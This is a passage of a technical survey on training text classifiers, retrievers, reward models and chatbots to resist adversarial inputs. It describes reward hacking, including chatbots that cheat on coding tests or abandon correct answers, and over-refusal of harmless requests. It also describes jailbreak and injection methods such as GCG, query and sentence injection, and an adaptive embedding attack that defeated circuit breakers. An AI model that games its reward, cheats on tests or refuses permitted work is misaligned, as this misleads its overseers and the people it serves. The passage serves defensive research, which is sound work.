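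Augmentation with swapped terms can improve one measure of fairness while worsening another. On comments that mention race, it reduced the average effect of a swap on BERT's output from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points, but the difference between Black and white groups in the share of toxic comments missed rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points. Attribution penalties consistently reduced such differences, usually with little or no loss of accuracy, and combining them with other methods worked better than using either alone.

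### Whether a low attribution means that the model ignores the term

An attribution penalty acts on a measurement of the model, which can fall without the model's behaviour changing. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, demonstrated this by merging a classifier with a second network that dominated its gradients but left its predictions unaffected. Gradient-based methods then identified irrelevant words as important. Because they designed the second network to mislead these methods, the result shows only that ordinary training could hide a term's influence, not that it usually does.

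Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues tested whether a high attribution for a race term still predicted a large change in output when they swapped the term in models trained with attribution penalties. Occlusion and several gradient-based measures remained informative. Attention-based measures became much less informative, especially when the penalty had also used attention, and Integrated Gradients lost some of its value after training with gradient-based penalties. A developer should therefore not check a model with the same attribution measure that was penalised in training. Swapping the term and comparing the outputs tests the behaviour directly. Liu and Avci did this with template sentences, so their model's improvement was more than a change in attributions.

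Conversely, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) found in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* that making a hate-speech classifier's predictions fairer did not remove differences between groups in how well its attributions matched the words people had marked as important. Stronger regularisation reduced these differences but also lowered accuracy.

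### Identity terms in 2025 and 2026

Later work extends this kind of rule beyond word lists. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) separates the network's representation of a text into factors such as motivation and style, reverses the style, and penalises any change in the hate prediction. This covers differences that no word list contains, provided the network has separated the factors correctly.

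Without such a penalty, current language models still respond to identity terms. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven different groups. All four had at least 95% balanced accuracy on the full benchmark, but changing only the group changed the verdict on 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates. The differences in false alarms that Garg and colleagues had found largely disappeared when the sentences were otherwise identical. The main fault was instead that two models more often missed hateful statements about women. For Hy4 Preview, the worst model, the miss rate was 8.3 points higher for women than for the other groups. It often described the statements about women as personal dislike, but classified the same words as an attack on a group when they referred to another group.

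Wang and Song also tried stating the rule in the prompt by adding the benchmark's definition of hate speech. The definition lists sex among the protected characteristics, but the difference for women remained. One model also began to miss more hateful statements about immigrants, whom the definition does not mention.

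## Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

Some language models give a text a score instead of a label. A dense retriever turns a search query and every passage in a collection into vectors, and scores each passage by how closely the direction of its vector matches that of the query's. A reranker scores one passage at a time, processing it together with the query. This is slower, so search systems use rerankers only to reorder the best passages from a retriever. A reward model scores a chatbot's answer to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of answers, one that people chose and one that they rejected, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

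Failure is easy to define for these models. A retriever or reranker fails when it scores an irrelevant passage above a relevant one, and a reward model fails when it scores a rejected answer above a chosen one. These definitions apply to any topic and don't require anyone to decide which outputs count as harmful, as they must for a chatbot that can write anything.

### Unrelated text in a good passage

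Anyone who can add pages to a search index can try to exploit a retriever. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) took the passage that a model scored highest for a query, inserted a random sentence at the start and added the altered passage to the collection. Five retrievers ranked it in their top five in 33–66% of trials and first, ahead of the original, in 2.5–9.9%. When Tamber and Lin wrote the query three times before a string of random words, one retriever ranked the result first 43.5% of the time.

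When GPT-4o graded relevance from 0 to 3, inserted queries almost never misled it. But it gave a 3 to 53.2% of relevant passages that began with a random sentence, although a 2 would have been more accurate because that grade covers answers hidden among other material. Classifiers trained to detect such insertions often failed too, especially on unfamiliar topics and styles.

### Five attacks

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin trained retrievers, rerankers and reward models against several attacks and tested whether training against one attack helped against the others.

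| Attack | Change to the text | Starting text | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| String edits | inserts, deletes or swaps characters; duplicates, deletes or swaps words | irrelevant passage or rejected answer | it outscores the relevant or chosen text |
| HotFlip swaps | replaces tokens, guided by the gradient of the score | the same | the same |
| Masked-model swaps | replaces words with others that a language model finds plausible in context | the same | the same |
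| Sentence injection | adds an unrelated sentence | relevant passage or chosen answer | its score rises at all |
| Query injection | adds the query | irrelevant passage | it ranks first |

A beam search applies the edits and swaps, trying 256 altered texts at each step, keeping the best 16 and continuing for up to 512 steps. HotFlip also needs access to the model's parameters.

After so many steps, the text may have become relevant. In one example, the query was whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the original passage was about trees. The masked-model swaps turned the second half of the passage into a garbled warning about coffee poisoning, so a higher score was not clearly a mistake. The near-100% success rates for these swaps therefore probably overstate the fault.

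### A penalty for scoring above the original

The task loss is the cross-entropy of picking the relevant passage out of eight, or the chosen answer out of two. For string edits, HotFlip swaps and sentence injection, Tamber and colleagues alter each training text by a single step and add a squared hinge penalty:

$$R = w\,\max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

$s$ is the score, $x$ the original text, $x'$ the altered text and $w$ the weight. For query injection, $x'$ is an irrelevant passage containing the query, and the penalty compares it with the relevant passage instead of its original. Only HotFlip uses the current model's gradient to choose the change. The paper describes no search for the string edits or the inserted sentences, so training on them is closer to a targeted penalty on random perturbations. The paper calls all of it adversarial training.

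The PGD variant shifts the token embeddings one step in the direction that raises the task loss, and trains on the task loss at both the original and shifted embeddings. Paraphrase training penalises the squared difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase, regardless of which score is higher.

Suppose a reward model gives a chosen answer 3.0 and a rejected one 2.0. The task loss is $-\ln\big(1/(1+e^{-1})\big) = 0.31$.

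| Change | New scores, chosen and rejected | Task loss | Squared hinge, $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 and 2.0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Token swap in the rejected answer | 3.0 and 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated sentence in the chosen answer | 3.4 and 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Unrelated sentence, score falls | 2.7 and 2.0 | 0.40 | 0 |

The third row shows why the choice of penalty matters. An unrelated sentence has raised the chosen answer's score, which lowers the task loss, so training on that loss would reinforce the fault. The same problem arises when deleting words makes an inference model more confident. PGD searches for shifts that raise the task loss, not for ones that raise a chosen answer's score. This may partly explain why it protects poorly against injected sentences.

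As with attribution penalties, the weight depends on the scale of the quantity being penalised. A retriever's scores are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so even a harmful rise is tiny once squared and needs a large weight. The medium weight for string edits was 65,536 for the retriever, 2 for the reranker and 0.5 for the reward model.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, searched for synonym swaps that raise a passage's score and penalised any resulting change in the ranking. Zhang and colleagues had earlier split error into ordinary error and error near the decision boundary, and Liu's group extended that split to rankings. They report that their method protected against synonym swaps better than data augmentation or ordinary adversarial training, but they did not train against inserted text.

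### Which training helps against which attack

The table shows the results at medium training strength. The edit and swap columns give the average number of steps the attack needed, counting a failed attack as 512 steps, so higher is better. The injection columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Quality is a standard ranking score (NDCG@10) for retrievers and rerankers, and accuracy on human preferences for reward models.

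| Training | String edits, steps | HotFlip, steps | Masked-model, steps | Sentence injection, % | Query injection, % | Quality on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retriever** | | | | | | |
| Standard | 62.7 | 16.2 | 33.9 | 31.2 | 4.31 | 57.0 |
| String edits | 161 | 20.3 | 38.5 | 29.5 | 3.48 | 57.4 |
| HotFlip | 66.4 | 18.4 | 35.2 | 30.2 | 3.74 | 56.8 |
| PGD | 80.2 | 17.4 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 3.99 | 58.1 |
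| Injection | 63.8 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 10.2 | 1.70 | 57.0 |
| Paraphrase | 62.0 | 16.1 | 34.1 | 29.6 | 3.88 | 57.3 |
| Combined | 163 | 24.2 | 44.0 | 10.4 | 1.28 | 57.7 |
| **Reranker** | | | | | | |
| Standard | 122 | 61.8 | 87.6 | 21.1 | 3.08 | 61.5 |
| String edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0 | 3.05 | 62.1 |
| HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8 | 2.96 | 61.5 |
| PGD | 168 | 76.2 | 90.9 | 20.1 | 3.29 | 62.2 |
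| Injection | 112 | 52.4 | 82.5 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 61.9 |
| Paraphrase | 114 | 55.4 | 87.5 | 21.1 | 2.57 | 62.3 |
| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 62.4 |
| **Reward model** | | | | | | |
| Standard | 97.9 | 93.8 | 48.6 | 2.33 | – | 63.3 |
| String edits | 256 | 176 | 71.4 | 1.79 | – | 63.0 |
| HotFlip | 226 | 258 | 76.2 | 2.04 | – | 63.2 |
| PGD | 148 | 123 | 65.8 | 1.99 | – | 63.3 |
| Injection | 163 | 142 | 73.5 | 0.03 | – | 63.4 |
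| Paraphrase | 128 | 118 | 61.3 | 2.23 | – | 62.7 |
| Combined | 276 | 272 | 83.1 | 0.03 | – | 62.9 |

Training on string edits or token swaps generalised well to other edits and swaps. For the retriever, training on string edits protected better against HotFlip swaps than HotFlip training did, although string edits need no gradient.

Neither kind of training reliably helped against inserted sentences. Training the retriever with string edits, HotFlip or PGD reduced the success of sentence injection by at most three percentage points, while injection training reduced it by 21. Training the reranker with string edits made sentence injection slightly more successful. For the reward model, PGD helped only at the medium setting, which is the one shown in the table. Sentence injection succeeded 2.33% of the time without PGD training, 3.97% after weak training, 1.99% after medium and 4.01% after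 strong.

The effect of injection training on robustness to edits and swaps depended on the kind of model. It did almost nothing for the retriever, made the reranker easier to attack, and made the reward model harder to attack, by more than PGD did. The paper also uses a rank correlation to measure how consistently robustness rises with training strength. For the reward model, the correlations under string edits, HotFlip and masked-model swaps were 0.64, 0.46 and 0.43 with injection training, and 0.40, 0.35 and 0.17 with PGD.

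Combined training applies PGD to every text, along with one alteration chosen at random from the other methods, excluding paraphrases. It was the best or close to the best in most columns. Ordinary quality rose by 0.7 points for the retriever and 0.9 for the reranker, and fell by 0.4 for the reward model. The reward model was still far from secure. With 512 steps, string edits succeeded 62.7% of the time, down from 93.3%, and masked-model swaps succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%.

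Larger models are not necessarily safer. Among three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong family of reward models, sentence injection succeeded 0.46% of the time against the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.56% against the one with 3 billion and 2.01% against the one with 8 billion. The 3-billion-parameter model was the hardest to attack with edits and swaps.

### Weak attacks flatter a defence

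Tamber and colleagues repeated the string-edit attack on the retriever with a smaller search of 128 steps and 64 candidates per step, about a sixteenth the size of the full search.

| Attack success, % | Small search | Full search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.2 | 99.7 |
| Strong string-edit training | 9.3 | 78.0 |

Most attacks still succeed against the defence with the full search, although they take an average of 263 steps instead of 63. With the small search, the defence seems to have nearly solved the problem, so a single success rate means little without the size of the search.

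### Reward models that are harder to exploit

In RLHF, the chatbot effectively becomes the attacker, because training pushes it towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score keeps rising but the quality of the answers stalls or falls.

To test whether their defence reduces it, Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an ordinary reward model and with two adversarially trained ones, at medium and high strength, each under two settings of the usual penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the chatbots' answers to 1,774 prompts. With the weaker penalty, the chatbot trained with the high-strength reward model won 46.5% of the comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model won 42.5%, with the rest tied. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. The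 medium-strength model did about as well, and all four differences from the ordinary model were statistically significant.

The chatbots trained with robust reward models also drifted less from the original, which is indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The judge still preferred the answers of the chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model to the original's by 55.5% to 39.2%, so the experiment shows a modest gain in quality rather than the prevention of a collapse. Better accuracy doesn't easily explain the gain, because the high-strength reward model scored almost the same as the ordinary one on preference benchmarks (67.1% and 66.9%).

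### Training an attacker to write bad answers

A chatbot in RLHF writes whole answers and does not merely edit existing ones. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore trained a language model to write answers that a reward model overrates. Their method, Adv-RM, works like this:

1. Take the reward model under attack and a second one. Train the attacker to maximise $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, where $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's, while keeping $R_1$ above the average for ordinary answers. With $\lambda = 10$, an answer that scores 1 and −2 earns 21, and one that scores 1 on both earns −9.
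2. Keep the answers on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each with an ordinary answer, label the ordinary one as chosen, add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and train the reward model from scratch with the usual task loss.
4. Attack the new model and repeat.

Human judges confirmed that the attacker had fooled Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model in every case they checked, and Nemotron 340B in 79%. TextFooler's success rate was under 20% on both. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, and Nemotron 340B gave high scores to answers without punctuation.

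After two rounds of training, the attack no longer worked. In RLHF, the chatbot kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable than with a method that uses random answers to other prompts as rejected examples, so searching was worth the extra computation here, unlike with name swaps in reading comprehension. Searching took about three times the computation of normal RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the chatbot worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the attacker's answers being too alike. The method also misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate.

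Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared Adv-RM with two other uses of an attacker. Their attacker, the Hacker, learns to exploit a fixed reward model while a classifier, the Auditor, learns to recognise the Hacker's answers from the reward model's internal activations. During RLHF, they multiply each answer's score by a power of the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine. For comparison, they retrained a reward model on the Hacker's answers without an Auditor.

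| Llama-3.1-8B | Gives up correct answers under disagreement, % | Length of summaries, tokens | Cheats on coding tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 198 | 36.4 |
| Retraining on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 |

Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining is a one-time fix that the chatbot can eventually get around, while the Auditor continues to monitor it. But they freeze the Auditor before RLHF begins, so, like the retrained reward model, it cannot adapt. Its advantage more likely comes from having trained against a changing Hacker, or from its access to the reward model's internal activations. In their tests, genuine and exploitative answers with similarly high scores often produced different activations.

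### Why paraphrase training gave different results

Paraphrase training did little in the transfer tests, but Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found it much more useful. They trained a reward model to predict human ratings and added to the training loss ten times the squared difference between its scores for an answer and a paraphrase of that answer. Data augmentation used the same paraphrases, labelled with the original ratings. They altered the prompts and answers of a standard benchmark in 28 ways, such as adding typos, quotation marks or irrelevant instructions, and measured how often the model still preferred the better answer.

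| Accuracy on original → altered inputs, % | Standard | Data augmentation | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalised model had the smallest drop in accuracy in every category, but part of the improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original inputs. On chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 3.1 came from doing worse on the originals. On altered inputs, the penalised model was less accurate than the standard one on safety but more accurate in the other three categories, even though it had never trained on most of the alterations. When Wu and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers or to choose training examples for a chatbot, a language-model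 judge preferred the penalised model's results, in up to 59% of cases.

Wu and colleagues apply fixed alterations, usually to both answers, whereas the transfer tests in the other paper search for changes that raise one text's score. A model can give stable scores under ordinary rewording and still have weaknesses that a search will find. The penalty also treats rises and falls in score alike, which suits paraphrases but not inserted text, where a fall is often correct.

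### Leaving the reward model's training alone

Other defences do not retrain the reward model at all. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change how the chatbot learns from the scores. RLHF typically makes answers more likely if they score above the average for their prompt and less likely if they score below it. Their method calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move an answer across the average:

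$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h}\rVert}$$

$A_j$ is the answer's distance from the average score, $h_j$ is its vector inside the reward model and $\bar{h}$ is the average vector. An error of size $\Delta_j = |A_j|/\|h_j-\bar{h}\|$ would be enough to erase the answer's distance from the average score. Training multiplies the answer's influence by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error to guard against. For example, if an answer scores 0.6 above average and its vector is 3 away from the average vector, $\Delta_j$ is 0.2. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the answer counts half as much as usual. Chatbots trained this way won more comparisons than those from competing methods in most tests.

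*HARVE* (2026) instead edits the reward model's last layer. It uses a few pairs of good and exploitative answers to find the internal directions associated with exploitation, then removes those directions from the weights that produce the score. PURE similarly removes a dominant direction from a text's vectors. On 1,203 pairs of good and exploitative answers and eight reward models, HARVE improved robustness more than fine-tuning did and preserved general performance.

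## Chat models that should refuse harmful requests

Chatbots write open text rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway and give a harmful answer. A model can also fail through over-refusal, in which it turns down a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, because it resembles a harmful one.

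Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, contrast adversarial training for chatbots with adversarial training for classifiers. Training a classifier this way aims to keep the label the same when the input changes slightly, whereas the aim for a chatbot is that no prompt should produce harmful text. A defence for a chatbot therefore needs no synonym list or measure of how similar two prompts are, but it does need a way to decide which answers are harmful. Researchers usually use another language model for this. Several of the papers here use StrongREJECT, a judge that scores each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful).

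In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort jailbreaks into seven classes. Some attacks use the model's probabilities or gradients to guide a search, some make small edits to the text, and some have another language model write and revise the prompt. Others disguise the request as a different task, steer the model over several turns of conversation, exploit specific weaknesses such as poor handling of rare languages, or vary prompts that people wrote in advance.

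### Adversarial training on prompts, embeddings and activations

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues introduced an early form of adversarial training for chatbots, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), in *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks. R2D2 keeps a pool of attack prompts. During training, it repeatedly takes some of them, improves them against the current model with a few steps of GCG, and trains the model to refuse the results. GCG uses gradients to find a string of tokens to append to a request. Keeping the pool avoids starting every search from scratch, but searching through text is still slow.

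Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) shifted the prompt's embeddings instead, as FreeLB had done for classifiers. This takes orders of magnitude less computation. *MixAT* (2025) combines altered prompts with shifted embeddings.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the shift deeper in the network, to the activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, write its objective as

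$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\varepsilon}\;\Big[L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a refusal and $\tilde y$ is a harmful answer. The function $f_\theta$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, $g_\theta$ is the rest, and $\delta$ is the shift. $L$ is cross-entropy, so the expression in brackets is the logarithm of the harmful answer's probability minus that of the refusal's. In their version, training goes like this:

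1. Run a harmful request through the model and add a shift to its embeddings and to the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24.
2. Use the gradient to change the shift so that the harmful answer becomes more likely and the refusal less likely. Keep the length of the shift below 6. Repeat this 16 times.
3. Hold the shift fixed and update the model so that it refuses despite the shift.
4. Repeat with other requests, for 500 steps in total.

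Suppose the refusal has a probability of 0.6 and the harmful answer 0.1. The objective is then ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.8. If the search finds a shift that lowers the refusal's probability to 0.2 and raises the harmful answer's to 0.5, the objective rises to 0.9, and training lowers it again.

Training can lower this objective indefinitely by making the harmful answer less likely, and the model may lose other abilities in the process. Hu and colleagues prevent this in their embedding version by penalising any change in the model's outputs on harmless conversations. They also drop the limit on the length of the shift and restrict only the number of search steps.

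### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) penalised the model's activations directly, without searching for adversarial prompts. They reasoned that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, so a defence that acts while the model is producing that answer doesn't need to anticipate the prompts.

Their method uses two sets of texts. The first contains harmful content, and the second contains ordinary conversations and other material on which the model should not change. Let $h_0$ be the activations of the original model, which stays frozen, and $h$ those of the model in training. The two penalties are

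$$R_{\text{harm}}=\max\big(0,\;\cos(h_0(x_s),\,h(x_s))\big),\qquad R_{\text{keep}}=\lVert h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\rVert_2$$

where $x_s$ is a harmful text and $x_r$ a harmless one. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations on a harmful text are (3, 4) and the new ones are (4, 3), the first penalty is 0.96. Turning the new ones to (4, −3) reduces it to zero. On a harmless text, a change from (3, 4) to (3, 3) gives a second penalty of 1.

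Training minimises $c_sR_{\text{harm}}+c_rR_{\text{keep}}$, with weights that change over the $T$ training steps:

$$c_s=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big),\qquad c_r=\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

With $\alpha=10$, the weights start at 10 and 0 and both end at 5. The model therefore first learns to disrupt harmful content and then recovers its normal behaviour on everything else. Zou and colleagues apply both penalties at layers 10 and 20.

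A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely produces the activations that the first penalty is supposed to change. The researchers therefore deleted the requests from some training texts and kept only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the harmless set to preserve the model's ability to refuse.

When the penalty works, the model often writes nonsense instead of a polite refusal. Searching replies for phrases such as "I can't help" would miss these cases, so Zou and colleagues also counted a reply as a refusal if a language model assigned its text a very low probability.

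### Comparisons from 2026

Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with each method for the same number of updates, then attacked it with 100 harmful requests. They also proposed distributional adversarial training (DAT), which uses a diffusion language model. This kind of model can fill in any part of a text, so it can write a prompt to fit a given harmful answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best against the undefended model, and trained on those with embedding shifts.

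The first six result columns show the percentage of requests for which an attack succeeded. The next shows how often the model answered harmless but alarming-sounding requests from the XSTest test, as a percentage. The last shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Training of Llama-3-8B, in % | GCG | Prompts revised by another model | Random edits | Plain request, repeated | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
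|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Embedding shifts | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 | 63.6 |
| DAT without embedding shifts | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 |
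| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |

DAT appears far more robust than the other methods, but it is the only one that trained on diffusion prompts, and one of the five test attacks uses prompts from the same kind of generator. The other four attacks together broke at most 18 of the 100 requests for DAT, 17 for embedding shifts and 10 for MixAT. These maximums assume that no two attacks succeeded on the same request. The results for Qwen2.5-14B are similar. At least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests with DAT, compared with 75% with MixAT, but the two methods differ very little without the diffusion prompts.

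The two parts of DAT protect against different attacks. Training only on the generated prompts helped most against diffusion prompts but left the model vulnerable to random edits, and adding the embedding search fixed that weakness. Prompt quality also mattered. At equal levels of over-refusal, a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour resisted 78% of diffusion attacks, compared with 39% for one trained on the 16 least effective. Training on a single good prompt per behaviour gave 46% resistance.

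Every form of adversarial training that used embedding or activation shifts made Llama refuse more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from about a third. Circuit breakers seem to avoid this, but their training data included XSTest, so that score is not evidence either way. None of the methods lost more than three points on general knowledge.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently tested DAT in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, using seven attacks that do not include diffusion prompts. The table shows each model's average StrongREJECT score over these attacks, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how often it refused harmless requests from another benchmark, OR-Bench.

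| Training | Llama-3-8B, harm | Llama-3-8B, over-refusal, % | Qwen2.5-7B, harm | Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal, % | Mistral-7B, harm | Mistral-7B, over-refusal, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 10.0 | 29.4 | 5.6 | 50.8 | 1.2 |
| LAT | 6.6 | 38.4 | 10.2 | 21.5 | 12.7 | 4.7 |
| ReFAT | 7.2 | 29.9 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 12.1 | 3.6 |
| DAT | 6.3 | 27.4 | 8.7 | 15.4 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| Target-free LAT | 4.2 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 12.5 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

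Here DAT is only slightly better than LAT at preventing harmful answers, though it refuses fewer harmless requests.

ReFAT trains on shifted activations without searching for the shift. It subtracts the average activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones, then adds the difference to the activations on a harmful request so that the model processes it more like a harmless one. Its harm scores are close to those of LAT, which searches for the worst shift, and it refuses fewer harmless requests on all three models. As with name swaps in reading comprehension, searching for the worst case had no clear advantage over a simple rule.

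Chen and colleagues argue that LAT's search is too narrow because it always aims for the same kind of harmful answer. Their method looks for many shifts at once and needs no example of a harmful answer. It adds each shift at an early layer, measures the average change at a later layer, and makes these changes the columns of a matrix $C$. The search maximises the nuclear norm of $C$, which is large when the changes are big and point in different directions. For example, two shifts that both change the later layer by (1, 0) give a norm of about 1.4, whereas changes of (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 2.

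The benefit was largest against requests disguised as code. On Qwen2.5-7B, LAT only reduced the score for that attack from 23.3 to 19.9, while the new method reduced it to 6.3. In another test, 64 shifts chosen for their diversity protected the model as well as all 512. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, with no shifts, reached the lowest training loss but left the model much more vulnerable. The training data included 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench, so the over-refusal rates might be higher on a less familiar test.

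### Latent training against circuit breakers

Assogba and colleagues compared the two approaches on four models, using twelve kinds of jailbreak. Safety is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, and fluency is a judge's rating of how well the model writes its replies to harmful requests.

| Training | Safety | IFEval | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
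| **Gemma 2 2B** | | | | |
| None | 53.9 | 65.7 | 56.8 | 100.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 83.2 | 46.3 | 56.5 | 0.9 |
| LAT | 91.3 | 44.6 | 56.7 | 95.2 |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | | | | |
| None | 56.2 | 81.1 | 72.3 | 100.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 87.4 | 35.0 | 72.0 | 3.3 |
| LAT | 99.3 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 86.1 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| None | 67.5 | 84.5 | 68.2 | 99.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 74.3 | 85.3 | 68.4 | 99.4 |
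| LAT | 99.8 | 17.4 | 58.7 | 31.6 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | | | | |
| None | 53.3 | 80.2 | 74.3 | 99.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 86.2 | 77.0 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| LAT | 79.5 | 76.5 | 72.7 | 100.0 |

LAT was safer on three of the four models, but on Llama 3.1 it nearly destroyed the ability to follow instructions. Circuit breakers left that model's abilities intact but did little to make it safer. These results suggest that, on Llama 3.1, the settings were too strong for LAT and too weak for circuit breakers. Neither method let the researchers adjust the balance between safety and ability after training.

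Assogba and colleagues conclude that circuit breakers generally do worst of the methods they tested, because the utility score they use averages fluency with IFEval and MMLU. But they measured fluency only on replies to harmful requests, which circuit breakers are meant to disrupt. On IFEval and MMLU alone, circuit breakers average higher than LAT on every model, though by only half a point on Qwen2.5. Still, when a model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, nonsense is a worse reply than a clear refusal.

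The two methods also differ in how much computation training takes. Zou and colleagues needed 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. LAT runs its search at every training step. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that a search of eight steps takes about two-thirds of the computation. They reduced the total per step by 29.6% by running the search on a smaller copy of the model and training only a small set of added parameters. This made the model moderately less robust, and they tested it only on classifiers. DAT also requires generating 100,000 prompts and testing each on the model before training starts.

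### How the 2024 results looked

The first comparison of the two approaches had strongly favoured circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues tested versions of Mistral-7B with nine attacks and with plain requests. On average, the ordinary model complied with 76.7% of harmful requests, the R2D2 model with 31.7% and the model with circuit breakers with 9.8%. The R2D2 model had been trained to resist the GCG attack, and under that attack it complied with 7.8% of requests, compared with 11.2% for the circuit-breaker model. When another language model revised the prompts, however, the R2D2 model complied with 59.9% and the circuit-breaker model with 23.3%. Like the reading-comprehension models that learned to ignore the last sentence, the R2D2 model had mostly learned to resist one attack.

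The model with circuit breakers refused 3.4% of 500 ordinary requests from real users, compared with 2.0% for the unmodified model and 10.6% for R2D2. R2D2 also scored 6.00 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.53 for the model with circuit breakers. Part of these differences may come from the starting models, since R2D2 started from a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

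Circuit breakers also depend on their training data, but on which kinds of harmful content it covers rather than which attacks. When Zou and colleagues trained on a single category of harm, protection was strongest within that category and weaker for unrelated ones. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, protected better against other harms than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

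### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Zou and colleagues also attacked their models by optimising the embeddings directly, and report success rates of only 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to that attack, and it succeeded every time. The attack needs access to the model's parameters, so it threatens models that anyone can download more than those behind a company's interface. But it shows that the models still had harmful abilities and that the first test was too weak to elicit them.

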